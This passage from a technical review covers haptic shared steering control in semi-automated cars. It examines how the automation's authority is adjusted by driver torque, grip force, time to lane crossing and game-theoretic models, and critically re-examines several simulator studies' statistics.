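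*Human-Machine Interaction in Automated Vehicle* (Sentouh, Popieul and colleagues, 2014) describes a controller whose design includes a model of the driver. The controller responds to the driver's torque as well as the car's position and motion, and conflict is one of the things it tries to minimise. When the driver pushes the wheel away from the planned path, the motor therefore resists less than it would under an ordinary lane-keeping controller. This shifts authority without any stiffness command or change of weights. It is a form of yielding, since the automation still has only one path and lane keeping remains its aim throughout.

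The driver can swerve gently without switching off the automation. But the system leaves automatic mode if the driver's torque exceeds a threshold that depends on the situation, or if the wheel turns too fast, as may happen in a violent swerve.

In LAMIH's driving simulator, Sentouh and colleagues compared the controller with one designed without a driver model. The driver shared the steering through a first curve, let go of the wheel, and later had to take hold again to avoid three obstacles. With the driver model, avoiding the obstacles took less effort, and negative interference fell from 20 to 9 on the researchers' index. The ratio of negative to positive interference fell from 1.3 to 0.7.

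The index multiplies the driver's torque, the motor's torque and the wheel's turning rate. As written, the formula gives a negative value when the driver and motor both push left and the wheel turns left, so some agreement counts as interference. The figures are more useful for comparing the two controllers on the same course than for measuring conflict. Sentouh and colleagues say the work needs more participants.

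### When the driver's effort sets the level of help

The 2014 controller responds to the driver's torque but not to the driver's attention. *Shared Lateral Control with On-Line Adaptation of the Automation Degree for Driver* (Nguyen, Sentouh and colleagues, 2020) takes both into account by multiplying the motor's torque by a factor between 0.25 and 1. The factor depends on "driver activity", which combines the driver's torque with a monitoring system's score that ranges from 0 for a distracted or tired driver to 1 for a fully attentive one.

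Assistance is a U-shaped function of driver activity. It is greatest when activity is very low, because the driver may not be coping, and when it is very high, because the driver may be overloaded. In one simulation, a driver tried to make a lane change that the controller had not planned. While the driver's attention score was 0, the automation gave full assistance and prevented the manoeuvre. When the score changed to 1, the assistance factor fell to 0.25 and the driver changed lanes without difficulty.

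The U-shape works poorly when a driver pushes hard against the automation. With the published settings and an attentive driver, the factor is lowest when the driver applies about 45% of their maximum torque, and it is back above 0.9 at 75%. The formula treats high effort as a sign of overload, but a driver may also turn the wheel hard to avoid an obstacle. If the automation has not detected the obstacle, it resists this urgent correction with nearly its full strength.

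*Human-Machine Shared Driving Control for Semi-Autonomous Vehicles Using Level of Cooperativeness* (Nguyen, Rath and colleagues, 2021) adds the missing information about direction. Its index multiplies the driver's torque by the motor's and sums the product over a short period, so it rises when both push the same way and falls when they oppose each other. When the index drops below −3, the design treats the situation as a conflict and is meant to cut the automation's authority to a minimum. This threshold leaves room for sensor noise and brief changes of direction. Otherwise, the index and the driver's torque together determine the level of help, again through a U-shaped curve, with a floor of 0.2.

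That cut in assistance depends on the threshold acting as a separate rule. The formula for driver activity uses the index scaled from 0 to 1. If 0 stands for the worst conflict, driver activity is zero at that point and the U-shaped curve gives nearly full assistance, which is the opposite of what the researchers intend.

Their own results suggest that varying the assistance adds little. On a dry road with small errors in the vehicle model, the lowest value of the index was −9.3 with an autonomous controller that always gave full assistance. With a controller designed around a driver model, the lowest value was −3.37 under constant full assistance and −3.35 when the assistance varied. On a slippery road with larger errors, varying the assistance made the worst conflict more severe, lowering the index from −8.2 to −13.0. Most of the improvement therefore seems to come from including the driver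 in the controller's design, as the 2014 work already did.

The driver in these tests was a computer model keeping to a lane, and its typical torque was only about a fifth of the motor's. The researchers left obstacle avoidance and simulator trials for later. The tests therefore provide little evidence of how the system would work with a determined driver who wants to go somewhere else. By contrast, *Driver-Automation Cooperative Approach for Shared Steering Control Under Multiple System Constraints* reports tests of the driver-activity approach with a human driver in a moving-base simulator.

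*Driver-Automation Cooperation Oriented Approach for Shared Control of Lane Keeping Assist Systems* uses one controller to keep the lane and another to manage conflict. A supervisor switches smoothly between them, so a single formula doesn't have to serve both purposes.

### Other triggers and learned controllers

The trigger for shifting authority can be as simple as the torque threshold in George and colleagues' traded control, which turns off the motor regardless of why the driver is pushing. Other designs use the time left before the car leaves its lane, or grip force as a sign of the driver's impedance.

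*Composite Nonlinear Trajectory Tracking Control of Co-Driving Vehicles* (2025) uses a similar cooperativeness index but drops the U-shape. The driver gets most of the authority when the index is negative, and the automation gets more when it is positive, to relieve the driver. A hard push against the automation can therefore no longer be mistaken for a request for help. But the scheme blends steering commands in software, and it assumes that the driver is right whenever the two disagree, so a driver who steers towards an unseen car would also gain authority.

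*Safety-Critical Human-Machine Shared Driving for Vehicle Collision Avoidance* (2025) looks at the driver's competence instead. It scores the driver's ability to avoid a collision and their insight into the danger, each from 0 to 1, and sets the machine's weight to

γ = max(γ_min, (1 − insight) × (1 − ability))

If a driver scores 0.8 for insight and 0.5 for ability, the machine's weight is 0.2 × 0.5, or 0.1, unless the minimum γ_min is higher. A high score on either measure keeps the machine's weight small. The machine learns to steer by reinforcement learning, in which a program improves by trial and error, but it does not learn the formula for authority. The researchers keep that formula separate so that people can interpret how the system allocates authority, which would be harder if a neural network had also learned the weight.

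Authority can also shift over the course of training. *Cyber Racing Coach* (2025) teaches people to drive on a racetrack with haptic guidance that fades as their performance improves. At first the motor can counteract the learner's torque and give the automation full control, and by the end the learner steers alone. The automation yields based on the driver's performance over time, so it doesn't have to infer the reason for one sudden push.

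Other work tries to learn the driver's behavior, which both 2020 controllers take as given. Izadi and Ghasemi (2023), in *Learning and Leveraging Conventions in the Design of Haptic Shared Control Paradigms*, study how a driver and an automation adapt to each other and use this to design ways of transferring control during a steering conflict.

Ascencio Trejo, Pieters and Alcan (2026), in *Adaptive Shared Control with Online Bounded-Rational Human Behavior Estimation*, estimate a person's behaviour while the task is under way. Before the task begins, they compute a set of possible human strategies. The simplest is to ignore the robot, and the more sophisticated ones respond to what the person expects the robot to do. During the task, the robot compares the observed movement with what each strategy would have produced, giving more weight to recent evidence, and assigns each strategy a probability.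 It then chooses the action with the lowest expected cost across all the strategies.

In simulations of a standard control problem and a robot arm, this led to lower costs than responding only to the most likely strategy or averaging the robot's stored responses. But the method can describe people only in terms of the strategies it already has, all of which assume that the person shares the robot's goal. If the automation meant to pass an obstacle on the left, the method could recognise a driver who steers clumsily round that side, but it has no strategy that describes a driver who wants to pass on the right.

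## What simulator studies of adjustable authority found

The simulations gave the controller the driver's intent and impedance, which an experiment with people cannot do directly. Izadi ran the main test of impedance modulation with opposed steering directions on 27 drivers, and it also appeared as a 2022 journal article by Izadi and Ghasemi. Izadi estimated impedance from grip force and told participants which way to steer, so that intent did not have to be estimated.

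### From grip force to control authority

A force sensor on the steering wheel measured how hard each participant gripped it. Izadi recorded each person's lightest and firmest grip in trial runs and rescaled later readings to run from 0 to 1, which allows for differences in hand strength:

G_n = (G − G_min) / (G_max − G_min)

If a participant's grip ranged from 5 to 45 newtons in the trials, for example, a reading of 15 newtons would give (15 − 5) / 40, or 0.25. The system sorted the result into one of five bands. The band determined both the impedance that the controller assumed for the driver's arms and the weights on the two intended angles in its cost function.

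| Rescaled grip | Assumed impedance (two values) | Weight on driver's angle | Weight on automation's angle |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 to 0.2 | 0.1 and 0.02 | 0.01 | 0.99 |
| 0.2 to 0.4 | 0.25 and 0.04 | 0.25 | 0.75 |
| 0.4 to 0.6 | 0.5 and 0.06 | 0.50 | 0.50 |
| 0.6 to 0.8 | 0.75 and 0.08 | 0.75 | 0.25 |
| 0.8 to 1 | 1 and 0.1 | 0.99 | 0.01 |

The automation therefore has more control when the driver's grip is loose than when it is tight. The participant in the example would get a quarter of the weight. If their grip then relaxed slightly, from 0.21 to 0.19, their share would drop from 0.25 to 0.01, although the controller changes its impedance gradually, which makes the transition less abrupt.

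Izadi chose the impedance values rather than measuring the participants' arms. The dissertation's notation does not make it entirely clear which value in each pair is the stiffness and which is the damping, but either way the stiffness never exceeds 1, far below the averages that Tanaka and colleagues measured. Izadi used grip force to rank drivers' holds from loose to tight, but did not check how closely that ranking matched the actual stiffness of their arms.

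The table shows the adaptive scheme. The experiment compared it with an assistive scheme, which always gave a weight of 0.9 to the driver's angle and 0.1 to the automation's, and an active-safety scheme, which reversed those weights. All three adjusted the automation's impedance with the same kind of controller, so the experiment compared ways of setting the weights. No condition kept the impedance constant or had the automation adopt the driver's path.

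### Twenty-seven drivers and ten obstacles a run

Participants drove a fixed-base simulator at a constant 13 metres per second. Each run had ten obstacles, two metres wide, on the road's centreline. Each obstacle appeared when the car was 40 metres away, which left about three seconds to avoid it. The automation's path passed five obstacles on the left and five on the right. An arrow on the screen showed the driver which side to take, and a message specified a tight or loose grip. At six of the ten obstacles, the arrow pointed to the opposite side from the automation's path. The drivers knew this could happen and that they might feel the wheel resist.

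Each person drove two runs with each scheme, for a total of 540 obstacles per scheme. The table gives the number of obstacles hit and the average peak differential torque for the assistive, adaptive and active-safety schemes, in that order.

| Directions and requested grip | Obstacles per scheme | Hits | Peak differential torque (mN·m) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Same direction, tight grip | 108 | 5 / 0 / 5 | 22.64 / 17.39 / 20.77 |
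| Same direction, loose grip | 108 | 2 / 0 / 1 | 25.25 / 19.25 / 20.98 |
| Opposite directions, tight grip | 162 | 3 / 1 / 5 | 32.35 / 37.10 / 44.64 |
| Opposite directions, loose grip | 162 | 2 / 5 / 4 | 28.88 / 38.77 / 55.04 |
| All | 540 | 12 / 6 / 15 | 27.95 / 30.09 / 38.3 |

Two figures in the bottom row differ from Izadi's. The dissertation lists 4 total hits for the adaptive scheme, but its entries of 0, 0, 1 and 5 add up to 6, which raises the hit rate from 0.7% to 1.1%. It also lists an average torque of 34.96 for the active-safety scheme, but weighting the entries by the number of obstacles gives about 38.3.

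The adaptive scheme had the fewest hits, and Izadi reports that its rate was significantly lower than that of either alternative (p = 0.0005 and p = 0.0004). A p-value is the probability of a difference at least this large arising by chance alone. Counts this small can't support that much confidence. If a hit were equally likely under two schemes, a split at least as uneven as 6 to 12 would occur by chance about 24% of the time, and one at least as uneven as 6 to 15 about 8%. Even this check may overstate the evidence, because it treats every hit as independent when one struggling driver could account for several. One of the reported tests also had 8,447 degrees of freedom, which is roughly the number of independent observations, but the experiment included only 1,620 encounters with obstacles. The analysis may have counted many measurements from the same encounter separately.

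Five of the adaptive scheme's six hits happened when drivers with a loose grip had to steer against the automation, a condition in which the scheme gives the automation control. A driver who followed both instructions on the screen might be steering right with relaxed hands while the controller put 99% of its weight on going left. Izadi reports that hits in this condition were significantly more likely under the adaptive scheme than under the other two. But the same caution applies here, because five hits against two or four is weak evidence that the adaptive scheme is worse.

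### Torque, clearance and timing

When the driver and automation steered in opposite directions, peak differential torque rose under every scheme, and it rose most under active safety. On average, the adaptive scheme's peak torque fell between those of the other two. Izadi concludes that the adaptive scheme produced less torque than the assistive scheme, which contradicts the results table. The difference between the adaptive and assistive schemes narrowly missed the study's significance threshold of 0.02, while the difference between the adaptive and active safety schemes was significant.

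The axes of the graphs give torque in millinewton-metres, so the highest average, 55, would be 0.055 newton-metres. A 30-gram weight hanging from the rim would produce about that much, and it is little more than a quarter of the torque at which George and colleagues' system handed over control. The simulator's torque sensor had a range of 50 newton-metres. Either the participants met almost no resistance or the unit is wrong, so the figures are safer for comparing the schemes than for judging how strong the conflict felt.

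The results for a loose grip and opposite directions are also hard to reconcile with the weights. The adaptive scheme should have put a weight of 0.99 on the automation's angle, slightly more than the 0.9 under active safety, so drivers should have met at least as much resistance. Yet the peak torque was 39 under the adaptive scheme and 55 under active safety. Drivers also left much more room around the obstacle under the adaptive scheme. At its furthest, the car was 1.43 metres outside a safety boundary around the obstacle that allows for the car's size, compared with 0.42 metres under active safety.

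A plausible explanation is that participants tightened their grip when the wheel resisted, regardless of the on-screen instructions, and that the adaptive scheme then yielded. If so, the scheme's advantage came from responding to grip during the conflict rather than from the prescribed grip levels. The averages alone cannot confirm this.

Izadi measured lateral deviation as the root-mean-square distance from the centreline while the car went round an obstacle, counting only obstacles that drivers avoided. The deviation was 1.5 metres with the adaptive scheme, 1.7 with active safety and 1.9 with the assistive scheme, and it hardly changed with grip or direction. The dissertation treats a smaller deviation as a more efficient manoeuvre. By its own threshold, only the difference between the adaptive and assistive schemes was significant, although the dissertation concludes that the adaptive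 scheme was significantly better than both others.

Drivers also started to move away from the centreline about 1.5 metres earlier with the adaptive scheme than with active safety, or 0.12 seconds at the test speed. Izadi interprets this as a sign that drivers were better prepared to take or give up control. The difference was statistically significant but small for a manoeuvre with three seconds of warning.

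### What the instructions left out

Izadi gave a second path-following program the path that the arrows prescribed, and the program used it to estimate the driver's intended angle. The estimate would be wrong if a participant steered somewhere else. The experiment therefore tests how the automation should share the wheel once it has been given the driver's path, not how it should work out that path.

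Participants followed instructions in a message to hold the wheel tightly or loosely, so the results do not show whether people tighten their grip when they want control. All five performance measures describe the driving, not how much control the drivers felt they had.

The driver and the automation also both had information about every obstacle, and passing on either side was safe. The automation therefore never yielded to a driver who had made a mistake or who was correcting for something it had missed.

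### Stiffening near the edge of the lane

A system can also set the automation's authority according to the danger of leaving the lane, without estimating the driver's intent or measuring their grip. In an early version, Abbink and Mulder (2009) made the wheel stiffer the further the car was from a reference path along the centreline. Zwaan, Petermeijer and Abbink (2019), in *Haptic shared steering control with an adaptive level of authority*, report that this increased drivers' effort because it increased the conflict. Drivers tend to accept any position that is safe enough rather than looking for the best one. On a wide road, a driver half a metre from the centre may be in no danger, but under the 2009 scheme the wheel stiffened anyway and stayed stiff for as long as they kept that position.

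Drivers also disliked a design by Petermeijer and colleagues in which guidance switched on only when the car left a band in the middle of the road. *Adaptive steering wheel stiffness in driving with Haptic Shared Control* (Zwaan, 2018) reports that drivers found the design hard to predict and that the car tended to weave around the switching point.

Zwaan and colleagues therefore used time to lane crossing, the time until the car would cross the edge of its lane if it stayed on its present course. This one number depends on the car's speed, position and heading, and on the road's width and curvature. They calculated it for a range of turning rates around the current one, which gives a cone of possible courses and a separate margin on each side of the car.

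When the time to lane crossing, t, is more than two seconds, the stiffness stays at 0.0085 newton-metres per degree, the wheel's normal value in that simulator. Between two seconds and zero it follows a smooth curve:

K = 0.0085 + 0.017 × (1 + cos((t + 2) × π/4))

At one second the stiffness is about 0.0135, less than a third of the way to its maximum of 0.0255, so most of the increase comes in the last second. The researchers set the maximum at the highest multiple of the normal value that drivers accepted without complaint. Zwaan also kept the stiffness from rising further after the car left the lane, because a driver may have reasons for leaving it that the system does not account for.

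In the symmetric version, the wheel stiffened in both directions whenever either edge was close. In the asymmetric version, it stiffened only when the driver pushed towards the nearby edge, so steering back to safety stayed easy.

Fourteen drivers tried both versions in a fixed-base simulator, along with constant low stiffness, constant high stiffness and manual steering. They drove at 24 metres per second along a road with 16 curves that alternated between widths of 3.6 and 2.2 metres. Both adaptive versions reduced the average conflict torque on straight sections compared with constant high stiffness. Zwaan's fuller analysis found a similar reduction in wide curves, where drivers spent 30% of their time in conflict with the high-stiffness controller and 11% with the others.

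Zwaan and colleagues conclude that adapting the stiffness reduces conflict while keeping the safety benefits of a stiff wheel. The reduction in conflict is clear enough, but the evidence for the safety benefits is much weaker. In the most dangerous tenth of the times to lane crossing, constant high stiffness showed no significant advantage over constant low stiffness on any type of road. The only significant difference between controllers was in narrow curves, where the symmetric version kept larger margins than constant low stiffness.

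The adaptive controllers were also soft most of the time. Their average stiffness was less than a quarter of the way from the lower limit to the upper one even on narrow sections, and almost at the lower limit on wide ones, so much of the reduction in conflict may come from a lighter wheel. Adaptation did have its own effect on narrow roads, where drivers reversed the wheel less often than with constant low stiffness. Zwaan takes this as a sign of lower workload, although drivers' workload ratings did not differ between the controllers.

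The symmetric and asymmetric versions produced no significant difference in driving, probably because their stiffness differed by only about 10%. Zwaan also found that the drivers' turning rate varied about 3.5 times as much as the controller assumed. The controller therefore overestimated how much time was left and stiffened later and less than it should have.

Drivers' ratings of usefulness and satisfaction did not differ significantly between the controllers either. But in their comments, drivers who were comfortable with the automation's path preferred a stiffer wheel, while those who disliked the path rated stiffness worse. Zwaan concludes that authority determines how large a conflict becomes, but whether one occurs depends almost entirely on how well the driver's path matches the automation's.

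The task gave drivers no reason to leave the lane. If an obstacle had blocked the lane, both versions would have stiffened the wheel as the driver swerved towards the edge. That would be a poor response when the driver had seen the obstacle and the automation had not.

### When one party misses an obstacle

Bhardwaj and colleagues tested situations in which only the driver or only the automation knew about an obstacle. Eleven people drove at 10 metres per second past ten obstacles per run. In each run, two obstacles were invisible to the driver and two others were missing from the automation's data. The participants knew these numbers but not which obstacles were affected.

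The study compared haptic shared control, in which the automation's impedance was constant, with two forms of traded control. In one, the automation drove until the participant pressed a button. In the other, the participant drove until the automation predicted a collision and took over with a stiffer motor. The table shows the number of obstacles hit under each arrangement.

| Who could detect the obstacle | Obstacles per arrangement | Traded, driver takes over | Traded, automation takes over | Haptic shared control |
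|---|---|---|---|---|
| Both | 198 | 5 | 3 | 1 |
| Automation only | 66 | 4 | 19 | 3 |
| Driver only | 66 | 1 | 0 | 2 |

Haptic shared control had the fewest hits, 6 out of 330, but the overall difference between the three arrangements was not statistically significant. The clear result was the 19 hits when the automation had to take control from a driver who couldn't see the obstacle. Participants often held on to the wheel and resisted, so a stiff motor pulling against their hands was not enough to secure control. Bhardwaj and colleagues note that a steer-by-wire system, which can disconnect the driver, might behave very differently.

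Sharing control also introduced errors. When both the driver and the automation could detect the obstacles, each avoided all of them when driving alone, but together they hit 9 out of 594. Sharing control was far safer when one of them missed an obstacle, since a driver or an automation alone always hits an obstacle that it cannot detect.

Haptic shared control worked less smoothly when only the driver could see the obstacle. The car hit 2 of those 66 obstacles. When drivers avoided them, they began to move away from the centreline 2.4 metres later (about a quarter of a second at that speed) and swung further from it than when both the driver and the automation had detected the obstacle. Bhardwaj and colleagues think that participants assumed the automation had detected the obstacle and waited for it to act. They also suspect that their motor settings gave the automation more control than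 the driver, and suggest testing a lower or adaptive impedance.

Even with constant impedance, the planner kept recalculating its path from the car's current steering angle, so some of the good results may come from this replanning rather than from the feel of the wheel. Faults were also much more frequent than in real driving, and people who expect one obstacle in five to be missing from the automation's data are likely to be more alert than drivers who have not seen a fault for months.

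Izadi cites the weaker performance under automation faults as a reason for modulating impedance. However, the 27-driver experiment included no such faults, so it cannot show whether the adaptive scheme fixes this problem.

*The Effects of Driver Coupling and Automation Impedance on Emergency Steering Interventions* (Pan, 2020) describes a larger simulator experiment, in which 48 people experienced emergency steering by the automation. In one arrangement, the steering wheel was disconnected from the tyres and the automation had full control. In the other two, the wheel stayed connected and the automation had either high or low impedance. The experiment simulated two types of unexpected automation fault. High impedance led to significantly fewer collisions when the automation was right to intervene, but significantly more when it was faulty.

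This is the most direct evidence for the trade-off behind adjustable authority, since no single impedance was best in both situations. It also shows that, to choose low impedance during a fault, an adaptive controller must detect the fault or receive some sign from the driver that the automation is wrong. If the automation has not detected an obstacle, it depends on the driver's grip or torque to indicate that it should yield.

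### Taking over from full automation

Drivers may also need help just after the car has been driving itself. In *Highly Automated Driving*, van Dintel (2019) tested whether the automation should release the wheel gradually instead of all at once. Thirty people drove on a three-lane motorway in a moving-base simulator. The car drove itself at 100 kilometres per hour while they did another task, and then a beep and a flashing icon signalled them to take over. They had five or seven seconds before the automation reached its limit. Each person completed ten takeovers with traded control and ten with haptic shared control.

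Under traded control, the automation switched off when the driver applied more than 2 newton-metres of torque or pressed the brake. Under haptic shared control, the same actions reduced the automation's support and authority to a cooperative level, and it kept guiding the steering until the driver turned it off or returned to automated driving.

With haptic shared control, the car's sideways position varied significantly less around each participant's average path. Van Dintel takes this to mean that shared control can help drivers steady the car after a takeover. But drivers using it passed significantly closer to obstacles, and conflict torque was higher in the urgent takeovers than in the others. The guidance seems to have steadied the car partly by holding drivers back from sharp evasive manoeuvres.

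The way the automation chose its path probably contributed. It normally aimed for the centre of the current lane. When the driver steered towards a lane line and the time to crossing it fell below a threshold, the automation aimed instead for the centre of the next lane, following a smooth path that always took four seconds. A driver who swerved faster than this had to pull against the automation. In an urgent takeover, a driver who needed more than a second to respond would reach the hazard before the automation's lane change was complete. Van Dintel recommends more research on reference paths that can adapt to the driver.

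## How the automation adapts its intended path to the driver

To adapt its path, the automation needs a signal of where the driver wants to go and a rule for turning that signal into a new path. The most direct signal is the driver's torque on the wheel. More elaborate designs also model how the driver and the automation respond to each other, or train a program to change which side of an obstacle the automation prefers.

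### Planning from the driver's torque

LAMIH's 2014 controller let the driver push the car away from a fixed planned path. In *A New Scheme for Haptic Shared Lateral Control in Highway Driving* (2017), Benloucif, Nguyen and colleagues from the same laboratory passed the driver's torque to the planner. When the driver pushes left, the planned path moves left within the lane, and the motor helps steer the car there. The aim is to let the driver swerve with less effort and less opposing torque. They demonstrated the advantage in a driving simulator, with obstacles that the automation had not detected.

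In *Cooperative Trajectory Planning for Haptic Shared Control Between Driver and Automation* (2019), Benloucif and colleagues extended the method to lane keeping and obstacle avoidance in motorway traffic. Their planner builds the path from polynomials, using the current manoeuvre decision and a conflict-management function. It also uses information from driver monitoring, because a distracted driver can pull on the wheel by accident. A separate controller supplies the torque that keeps the car on the planned path. Several people drove with the system in a moving simulator, and both the driving data and the drivers' opinions favoured it. The researchers conclude that it reduces conflict and gives drivers more freedom to swerve within their lane.

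Polynomials are convenient here because a handful of coefficients defines a smooth curve. For example, a planner can move the path sideways by D metres over T seconds with

y = D·(10s³ − 15s⁴ + 6s⁵), where s = t/T

This curve starts and ends with no sideways speed or acceleration. Suppose, for illustration, that a planner uses it to shift the path by 0.25 metres for every newton-metre of torque, over three seconds. A steady torque of 2 newton-metres then moves the path by half a metre, but only 5 centimetres of that shift happens in the first 0.75 seconds, and 25 centimetres in the first 1.5 seconds. If the driver pushes harder partway through, the planner can calculate a new curve from the car's current position and sideways speed, so the path bends without a jump. The slow start is comfortable but poorly suited to emergencies, because a driver who needs to swerve faster has to pull against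 the motor, as with van Dintel's fixed four-second lane changes.

The driver's torque and the planned path also affect each other. As the car nears the position the driver wants, the driver pushes less, and a path that depends only on the current torque starts to move back. Suppose a driver who wants to be 0.6 metres further left pushes with 8 newton-metres for every metre still to go, and the car follows the planned path exactly. The car settles 0.4 metres to the left, where the driver is still 0.2 metres short and pushes with 1.6 newton-metres, just enough to hold the path there. A driver who pushes half as hard for the same distance gets only 0.3 metres. If the planner adds up the torque over time instead, both drivers reach 0.6 metres and can stop pushing, but the planner then needs another rule for when to return to the centre of the lane.

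A planner that responds to torque doesn't have to determine whether the driver intends a swerve or a slight correction, provided it can keep moving the path until the driver stops pushing. It therefore doesn't need an estimate of the driver's stiffness. A torque sensor supplies the main signal, and the 2019 version adds the monitoring system.

### A shift within the lane or a change of lane

A car 1.8 metres wide in the middle of a 3.5-metre lane has 0.85 metres of room on each side. If the intended path shifts 0.25 metres per newton-metre, a push of 3.4 newton-metres uses all of that room. If the driver pushes harder, the planner has to stop the path at the lane marking or treat the push as a request to change lanes.

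Benloucif and colleagues' planner takes the manoeuvre decision as a separate input. The driver can swerve within a predefined lane, but changing lanes requires a new manoeuvre decision. This prevents one hard push from causing an unwanted lane change, though the system still needs a way to detect that the driver wants to leave the lane.

*Haptic Shared Control in Steering Operation Based on Cooperative Status* (Nishimura, Wada and Sugiyama, 2015) estimates whether the driver or the automation has the initiative and whether their intentions agree. Both estimates use "pseudo-work", a measure of how much the driver's and the motor's steering inputs each contribute to the car's motion. For example, when a driver starts to change lanes against a lane-keeping motor, the driver's input moves the car and the motor's input opposes that movement.

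Their system then adjusts the strength of the lane-keeping assistance, so it yields to the driver without planning a path into the next lane. In simulator experiments, it estimated the state of cooperation appropriately and let drivers change lanes smoothly. Drivers' torque also changed more smoothly than with a system based on time to lane crossing. The researchers did not address sensor noise, which can cause wrong estimates. Such an error could be more serious in a path planner than in their system, because the motor would actively steer towards the wrong lane. *Intention-Based Lane Changing and Lane Keeping Haptic Guidance Steering System* (2020) combines lane-changing and lane-keeping guidance in one design that depends on the driver's intention.

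### Negotiation as a game

A planner that only responds to torque leaves out the fact that drivers respond to the automation too. Ghasemi and Yeravdekar (2019), in *Modelling Non Cooperative Human-Automation Interactions in a Haptic Shared Control Framework*, model the obstacle conflict as a game, in which each party's best choice depends on the other's. Yeravdekar (2020), in *Modelling Human-Automation Interactions in a Haptic Shared Control Framework*, gives the equations in full. With the weights left out, the two costs are

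J_H = ‖Y − R_H‖² + ‖θ_H‖²

J_A = ‖Y − R_A‖² + ‖θ_A‖²

Here Y is the car's predicted sideways position and heading, R_H and R_A are the paths that the driver and the automation aim to follow, and θ_H and θ_A are their intended steering angles. Each party's cost function penalizes straying from its own path and steering sharply. Both functions depend on both angles because the driver and the automation act on the same wheel.

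In a Nash solution, neither party can lower its own cost by changing its intended angle alone. To find it, Yeravdekar starts with both angles at zero, works out each party's best reply to the other, moves the angles part of the way towards those replies, and repeats the last two steps until the angles stop changing. In a Stackelberg solution, one party leads by committing to an angle and the other replies. In the textbook version, the leader knows how the other will reply and allows for it.

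A simplified game shows how these solutions differ. Let the driver's target for the wheel be +0.5 radians, to the right of the obstacle, and the automation's −0.5. Both have a stiffness of 1 newton-metre per radian, so the wheel angle θ is halfway between θ_H and θ_A. The costs are

J_H = (θ − 0.5)² + 0.25·θ_H²

J_A = (θ + 0.5)² + 0.25·θ_A²

The driver's best reply to the automation is θ_H = 0.5 − θ_A/2, and the automation's best reply to the driver is θ_A = −0.5 − θ_H/2. If each begins by aiming for its own target, 0.5 for the driver and −0.5 for the automation, the wheel stays at zero. The driver then does better by aiming for 0.75, and the automation by aiming for −0.75. Their replies keep moving apart and converge to +1 and −1, the Nash solution.

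| Solution | θ_H (rad) | θ_A (rad) | Wheel angle (rad) | Driver's torque (N·m) | J_H | J_A |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nash | +1.00 | −1.00 | 0 | 1.00 | 0.50 | 0.50 |
| Stackelberg, driver leads | +0.60 | −0.80 | −0.10 | 0.70 | 0.45 | 0.32 |
| Nash, automation adopts the driver's target | +0.33 | +0.33 | +0.33 | 0 | 0.06 | 0.06 |

The Nash solution leaves the car heading for the obstacle and makes the conflict worse. The driver and the automation each exaggerate their angle to offset the other's, so the driver pushes twice as hard as when each aimed for its own target.

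When the driver leads, they can foresee that a stronger push will provoke a stronger response from the automation, so they aim for only 0.6 radians. Both costs fall, but the wheel turns slightly to the left, the side the driver wanted to avoid. Leading here means committing first, which doesn't guarantee control. The conflict is resolved only in the last row, where the automation's target has changed.

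### Yeravdekar's simulations

Yeravdekar simulated an obstacle with two mirror-image paths around it, one passing three metres to each side. Each path moved out over 20 metres of road, held that offset for 30 and returned over another 20. With constant impedance, the Nash solution reproduced the deadlock when both parties had equal stiffness. Otherwise, the car moved towards the stiffer party's path.

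The Stackelberg solution moved the car partly towards the leader's path even at equal impedance, and Yeravdekar prefers it to the Nash solution when the automation's impedance is constant. It is unclear whose path that was, because the driver is the leader in the equations but the automation is the leader in the discussion of the results. The equations also take the automation's angle as given when calculating the driver's, so the driver does not anticipate how the automation will respond, as the leader would in the textbook version.

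Yeravdekar then added a controller that adjusted the automation's impedance. The automation's stiffness dropped almost to zero and the car followed the driver's path, whichever game the simulation used. The automation's intended angle grew to several times the driver's to compensate for the low stiffness. Yeravdekar interprets the larger angle as an effort to reduce the conflict. But a controller still tracking its original path would also compensate in this way, and R_A stayed the same throughout. The game changed the automation's steering angle but not the side of the obstacle it aimed for, and the car could follow the driver's path because the automation's stiffness dropped.

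A game of this kind can adapt the path only if something changes R_A. Li, Song and Cao (2020), in *Optimal Cooperative Path Planning Considering Driving Intention for Shared Control*, change it by planning a path that accounts for the driver's intention, and then model the steering with a Nash game. They tested the method on straight and curved roads, with different intentions for avoiding obstacles. The planned path kept adapting to the driver's intention, and conflict between the two paths decreased.

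*SoftNash* (2025) also changes the automation's side of the game, but does so by penalizing the automation's effort more heavily. The method applies to virtual fixtures, which are forces that guide a person's hand along a path. Twelve people used it in a three-dimensional tracking task with a haptic device. One parameter, τ, sets how assertive the guidance is. Setting it to zero gives the ordinary Nash controller, and higher values reduce the guidance forces and align them more closely with the person's input, while the system stays stable.

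In the obstacle game, raising the penalty weight on the automation's effort from 0.25 to 1 shrinks the automation's intended angle from −1 to −0.33 and the driver's from +1 to +0.67. The wheel moves from zero to +0.17, and the driver's torque halves. The automation's target is still −0.5, however, so in a car this would be closer to yielding than to adopting the driver's path.

These games require the automation to know the driver's path, stiffness and damping, and how the driver weighs accuracy against effort. Yeravdekar assumes the driver's impedance and intended angle are known and proposes estimating them later from measurements at the wheel.

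### Costs that allow a change of side

In their 2023 work on conventions, Izadi and Ghasemi let the automation change its preferred side by putting both paths into its cost. A convention is shared knowledge that develops through repeated interaction, such as the habit of passing oncoming pedestrians on the right. Drivers may differ in how they like to settle a conflict, so the researchers separate what belongs to the task from what belongs to the person. For each party, the cost is

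J = Σ [w_R·(y − r_R)² + w_L·(y − r_L)² + w_θ·θ_i²]

summed over the steps ahead. Here y is the car's sideways position, r_R and r_L are the paths to the right and left of the obstacle, and θ_i is the party's own intended angle. The distances from the two paths and the steering effort are the features of the task, which are the same for everyone. The weights express a party's preferences. The weights w_R and w_L add up to 1, so a driver with w_R = 1 has settled on the right, and one with w_R = 0.5 is undecided.

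This cost blends the two paths instead of choosing between them. If effort is left out, the lowest cost is at

y = w_R·r_R + w_L·r_L

If the two paths lie three metres to either side of the obstacle, a driver or automation that gives the right path a weight of 0.8 and the left path 0.2 has an ideal position 1.8 metres to the right. With equal weights, the ideal position is at the obstacle. An automation that gradually changes its preference from right to left therefore moves its ideal position through the obstacle, and it has to complete the change early enough for the car to avoid the obstacle.

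Izadi and Ghasemi then calculate what happens for each combination of the driver's and the automation's weights. Izadi shows that the costs meet the conditions for a single Nash solution, so each combination has one outcome. The researchers summarise it with two numbers:

J_coop = (J_H + J_A) / 2

J_comp = (J_H − J_A) / 2

The cooperative cost is the average of the two parties' costs, and the competitive cost is half the difference between them. Plotting both for a range of weights gives the convention map. The goal is a low cooperative cost and a competitive cost of zero. Minimising the total alone could favour one party at the other's expense. An existing approach deals with this by having one party compensate the other, but the amount has to be known in advance or calculated repeatedly, and repeated calculation may take too long on the road.

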